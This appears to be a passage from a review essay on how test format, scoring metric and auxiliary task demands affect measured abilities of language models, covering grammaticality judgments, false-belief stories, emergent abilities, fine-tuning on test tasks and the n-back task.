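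Many pairs in standard collections are not perfectly matched. White and Arase's passive sentences include "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" and "Andrea isn't responded by Irene", which differ in their verb and so in what they are about. With common words, the base models averaged 79.9% on one set of such pairs by direct measurement and 91.4% on the yes/no question. On a construction with a missing subject, however, direct measurement gave the higher score, 94.2% against 80.2%.

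Rare words are a less promising explanation. They made both sentences in a pair much less probable, but direct accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on average between the common and the very rare words. Yes/no accuracy fell by more than 3 points, so rarity can't explain the yes/no question's advantage.

The format matters more. White and Arase found that an opening statement about grammaticality, with no question, raised the base models' average from 76.8% to 79.7%. Chen and Jumelet got a similar effect by putting a sentence such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German") before the German pairs, and its equivalent before the pairs in other languages. The gains were largest in languages with little text. A bare sentence evidently gives a model too little information about what kind of text it belongs to, a problem unrelated to grammar. The problem is worse for post-trained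 models, because their training concerns conversations, where producing an isolated sentence is unusual. This kind of demand is the best explanation for Gemma 4 31B's score of 58.9%, since a model that had lost its knowledge of grammar could not score 88.3% on the question.

It explains less about base Qwen2.5-72B, which has had no such training. The opening statement recovers only about 3 of the 9 points between the model's direct and yes/no scores.

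### Do the two methods tap different knowledge?

Song and colleagues think they do. Their evidence is a test for introspection, by which they mean a model's access to its own probabilities. If a model consults its own probabilities to answer a question about two sentences, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict a very similar model's. Some of the models they tested were copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

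A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities. The correlations were low, never above 0.25. Nearly identical models alone would make a weak test, because their probabilities differed too little for introspection to show much. The result is more convincing because it also held across less similar models, and on nonsense sentences and random word sequences, where no correct answer could make the two measurements agree.

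The low κ is weaker evidence because two noisy tests of the same knowledge also disagree often. It needs to be compared with the agreement between two wordings of the same prompt.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for grammatical knowledge inside the network instead. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged the lists for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They classified each new sentence by which side of the midpoint between the averages it fell on. They derived the direction from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on the 67 sets of BLiMP sentences. The method worked on 13% of the sets in the smallest of 25 models, with 14 million parameters, and on 94% in the largest, with 14 billion.

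To check that the direction did not simply track string probability, the researchers derived it again from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The direction overlapped somewhat with other properties such as plausibility, but only about 11% of the directions fitted to grammaticality or to one of these properties carried over to the other. The method also classifies single sentences, which weakens the objection that models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only in pairs.

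On minimal pairs, the internal measure did worse than string probability in small models, by up to 13 points, and better in some larger ones, by up to 7. Prompting followed the same pattern. A network need not use the information that a researcher can extract from it, so these results do not establish that large models use this internal signal when they answer a question about grammar. One could test whether they do by altering the representation along the direction that the internal measure reads and seeing whether the answers change while the string probabilities stay the same.

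A third possibility is that large models learn explicit grammar from textbooks, style guides and discussions of other people's mistakes. Hu and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It would know as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it could not answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. The example suggests that text about grammar could improve prompted answers without changing how a model predicts ordinary sentences, though this remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same text, but removing all discussion of grammar for one of them. If the conjecture is right, only the prompted scores should differ, not the direct ones.

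These explanations are compatible. A demand imposed by the format accounts for much of the reversal in post-trained Gemma 4 31B, and the results for large base models are easier to explain if prompting draws on something that string probability doesn't capture. Under either explanation, Hu and Levy's warning applies to both measurements, because a low score on bare sentences is no better proof that a model lacks the grammar than a low score on a prompt.

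### When an easy test gives the wrong answer

Running several tests and believing whichever gives the highest score can mislead, as false-belief stories show. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models 192 versions of 12 stories built like the one about Maxi and the chocolate. They also included true-belief versions, in which the main character sees the object being moved. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as continuations of a final sentence, without asking a question, so the test combines direct measurement with forced choice.

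The final sentence came in two forms, "John thinks the book is in the" and "John goes to get the book from the". The word "thinks" raised accuracy on the false-belief stories and lowered it on the true-belief ones. In OLMo 2 13B, false-belief accuracy rose from 54% to 94%, while true-belief accuracy fell from 90% to 19%. Anyone who tested this model only on false-belief stories with "thinks" would conclude that it had almost mastered the task. Its average accuracy with "thinks" across both kinds of story was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

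The researchers also showed that the word "thinks" causes the effect. They calculated the difference in the 7B post-trained model's internal activity between the two forms of the final sentence, then added that difference while the model read stories without the word. Accuracy rose on false-belief stories and fell on true-belief ones, much as if the word had been there.

People have the same bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people on these stories. Both groups chose the original location more often after "thinks", and the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. The likely reason is that speakers tend to say "John knows" when they know something is true, so "John thinks" suggests that John is wrong. People's answers depended more than any model's on whether the character had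 seen the move, and only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to this. The best models got 74.5% of the stories right, against 82.7% for people. A test with only false-belief stories could not have revealed this difference, because a bias towards the original location would produce the same answers as an understanding of what the character saw.

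## Emergence and capability assessment

If small models can't handle a test's format, an ability they share with large models will seem to appear only at a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost nothing right, and Google's LaMDA did no better until it reached 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

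The definition of emergence is about abilities, but the evidence consists of scores. Wei and colleagues add that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, since better training data might lower it. They also describe how GPT-3 misled people by doing no better than chance on a test of word meaning, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture might be at fault, but PaLM, a later Google model without the architectural change they suggested, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

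### Metric or format

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. That is steady progress, but a metric that rewards only a fully correct answer requires five correct digits:

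P(all five right) = p⁵

The scores are then 0.03, 0.33 and 0.77, and the smallest model looks as if it can't add. The formula treats errors in different digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they are not, but it still roughly matches their results. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the strict metric.

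Partial credit of this kind doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, which is why Wei and colleagues had already called the metric an incomplete explanation. For these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the right one. With this score, the jumps they examined in LaMDA disappeared. But Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that the jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, remained under the Brier score.

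A demanding test format could make an ability seem to appear only in larger models. A model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter may spread its probability over A, B, C and D regardless of what it knows, and rescoring those probabilities won't recover that knowledge. Hu and Frank conclude from their experiments that the scale at which an ability shows up depends partly on when models can handle the test's demands. Schaeffer and colleagues can remove a jump in performance by rescoring the same outputs, but if the format causes the jump, researchers have to run a different test.

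In a simple version of this idea, a model's score is its competence multiplied by its chance of meeting the task's auxiliary demands. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Gradual competence | Chance of meeting the demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

Competence rises gradually from 0.70 to 0.90, while the score rises from near zero to 0.855. The score curve resembles the one from the five-digit sums, although the cause is different.

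Multiplying assumes that a model's chance of meeting the demand on a question doesn't depend on whether it has the ability to answer that question. The medium model would score 0.40 if it handled the format only on questions within its competence, and 0.20 if it handled the format as often as possible on questions beyond its competence. The calculation also gives no credit for guessing, so it suits production tasks better than forced-choice tasks.

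A real jump in competence can produce the same scores. Suppose competence is 0.07, 0.40 and 0.90, and the chance of meeting the demand is 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The products are again 0.035, 0.32 and 0.855. Because the scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, evaluators have to measure the demand separately. One way is to keep the question's format but make its content trivial, such as by asking which of the two numbered sentences contains the word "chair". If a small model does no better than chance on that, its failure on the grammar question is poor evidence about its grammar.

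### Does practice reveal an ability or teach it?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model, or trained it a little further, on the same examples of each kind of task. The differences between newer and older models shrank to about half a point.

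Researchers suspected that newer models led on MMLU because they had had more practice at similar tasks during their original training. To check, they ran two more tests in two formats each: ARC, which has science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The cloze format works like Hu and Frank's forced choice, in which the model never sees the answers as a list. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks a letter. Newer models had no significant advantage in the cloze format, but in the multiple-choice format they led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Their lead on MMLU also vanished in the cloze format, which suggests that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know more.

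Fine-tuning also lowered the threshold for emergence. Using only the older models, the researchers estimated how much training computation a model needed before its MMLU score rose above chance. Without fine-tuning, it needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the amount used to train Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, it needed 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less and close to the amount used for Pythia 410M. The metric was accuracy in both cases. Scores also became more predictable from computation, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale explaining 95% of the variation instead of 63%.

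Fine-tuning may have taught the small models something they had lacked, but I don't expect this to explain most of the shift on MMLU.

The fine-tuning questions came from other tests, and the full set of about 100,000 contained 30 million tokens, around a ten-thousandth of the Pythia models' pretraining data. The cloze version of MMLU provides better evidence. Its scores rise more smoothly with scale even without fine-tuning, so extra training can't explain the smoother rise.

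The objection is much stronger for GSM8K. The fine-tuning set for that benchmark contained about 600,000 mathematics problems, which could teach a small model a good deal of mathematics, and the study has no cloze version to measure what the models could do beforehand. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune models on lettered questions with trivial content, such as which of four words names a colour, to teach the format without teaching anything about MMLU's subjects. If the threshold still moved as far, the format would be responsible.

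The cloze format is not always the less demanding one. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung et al., 2026) compared the two formats in 22 models. On the harder ARC questions, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze. On HellaSwag, they averaged 34.4% with letters, where guessing would give 25%, and 70.8% with cloze. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list of options, while HellaSwag asks models to continue a passage, as base models are trained to do. Including up to ten worked examples in the prompt reduced the mismatch but often did not remove it. Evaluators therefore need to check which format is less demanding for each test.

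### Some absences are real

Small models do not have every ability that large ones show. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how a small model can fail to learn a task at all, even with unlimited data. They start with a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of features. The network has room for a limited number of features and keeps those with the highest utility:

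utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying each contribution by its task's share of the data gives the common task's first four features utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore ends up with none for the rare task, however long it trains. A network with room for five keeps the rare task's best feature, because the common task's fifth has a utility of only 0.04.

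In simulations, training small networks up to ten times longer did not improve their performance on a rare task. The networks learned a little of the task each time it appeared, but updates for the common tasks erased that learning before it appeared again.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Format is a poor explanation for the smaller models' failure, because each item was two tokens and a label, and the model only had to predict the label. The larger models' internal representations also captured the features needed for the tasks more fully. The researchers did not repeat the check with ten times more training on the language models, so the evidence that the failure is permanent comes from the simplified networks.

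They also note that post-training can teach a small model tasks it fails to learn from its original data. This strengthens the objection to the GSM8K result, since success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on their random initialisation. Larger models succeed more often, so average performance over many such models could rise smoothly with size even though each one acquires the ability abruptly. The paper's own experiments with small Pythia models link this abrupt change to the point in training when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. The choice of metric can't easily explain why some models of one size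 succeed and others fail, though the task's format could if only some of them learn to handle it.

### A misunderstood task or a missing ability

A model's errors can help distinguish a missing ability from a failure caused by auxiliary task demands. In the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, a person or model receives letters one at a time and has to decide whether each matches the one n places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on 2-back and 3-back than on 1-back, and concluded that it had a limited working memory, much as people do.

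Xiaoyang Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that weak models were doing a different task from the one they were given. They made each model name the letter it was using for the comparison, as in "a and k are different", so that errors would show which position the letter came from. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time. It almost always named the letter one place back, so it was doing 1-back well. Instructions and a full worked sequence didn't change this. In a separate experiment with short practice sequences and corrections, it never got two in a row right in ten attempts.

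Gemma 2 27B, which scored 57%, instead started with the right task and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. When the researchers planted 1-back errors in its earlier answers, it made more of them afterwards. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99% on 2-back, and on 10-back it still named the right letter 57% of the time. Up to 9-back, it assigned the highest probability to letters at the correct distance and lower probabilities to letters further from that distance. Hu and Lewis take this as a sign that it understood the task, so its falling score at larger distances is better evidence of a limit on retrieval than Qwen's failure is.

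Hu and Lewis's evidence about Qwen is strong but not conclusive. A model that understood 2-back but couldn't retrieve the right letter might use the previous one instead. In another experiment, the models recited the most recent letters before each answer, and even the weak ones improved significantly, so they could evidently retrieve the letters under some conditions. But reciting both spells out the task and lets the models rehearse the letters, so it's unclear which helped. Hu and Lewis report the result only for comparison, because rehearsal changes what the task measures.

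Misunderstanding can also distort comparisons with people. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022) tested eight models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the girl feeds are hungry". The models were almost perfect when the inner subject and verb were close together. When three words were added between them, as in "the girl beside the gates feeds", the models scored below chance. The paper concludes that their grasp of syntax is brittle compared with people's.

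Millière and Rathkopf explain that the people in the comparison on nested sentences had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) gave large models a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The benefit did not depend on the particular structures or vocabulary in the examples, so the models were probably not simply copying them. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may do no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first. A fair comparison would give both groups enough preparation to understand the task, or test both without preparation.

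### Choosing a test for a purpose

Passing a test shows that a model can do what the test requires in that format. It is good evidence of the ability only if the model couldn't have passed in some easier way, such as by favouring the original location in every false-belief story. A failure shows that the model did not do the task under those conditions. It is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the model handles the same format with trivial content, still fails when given examples and in other suitable formats, and its errors don't look like answers to a different task. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the current model, because further training might add the ability.

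The best format also depends on what the score is for. An evaluator checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs to estimate the most it could do, since an attacker can rewrite prompts, add examples or fine-tune the model if its weights are public. In the invented example, the medium model scores 0.32, but an attacker who removes the auxiliary demand gets 0.80. This evaluator should try several formats, take the best valid result and confirm it on fresh questions, because the best of many scores may be partly luck.

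A company that wants to use the same model to answer customers' questions needs a different test, one that includes the demands of ordinary prompts, because its customers will not tune theirs. For that purpose, 0.32 is the more useful figure. Fine-tuning the model only for the test would make the result a worse predictor of how the model performs with customers.

The strongest models of 2026 rarely struggle with simple instructions, but their developers often withhold token probabilities, so evaluators can't measure them directly. Hu and Frank left out closed models for this reason. Missing probabilities may matter little for testing grammar, since Song and colleagues found that models with 70 billion parameters or more did better when prompted than when measured by probability. They matter more when an evaluator wants to know whether a model that answered wrongly came close to answering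 correctly. Sampling many answers gives a rough estimate of the correct answer's probability, but measuring a probability of one in a thousand takes thousands of samples. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a tight limit on written reasoning can also hide an ability.

Leading models still fail some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The two scores differ in how many successes they require, not in how demanding the format is, so the drop is not clear evidence of a demand gap. If a model gets 97% of tries right and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time.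 Much of the drop could therefore come from occasional slips, which accumulate in the same way across the digits of a five-digit sum and make such sums look hard.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. A researcher could look for a demand gap by replacing the picture with a written description of each mug. If the models then answered correctly, their difficulty would be in seeing the mugs rather than counting them. Seeing the mugs is an auxiliary demand only if the question is meant to test counting.
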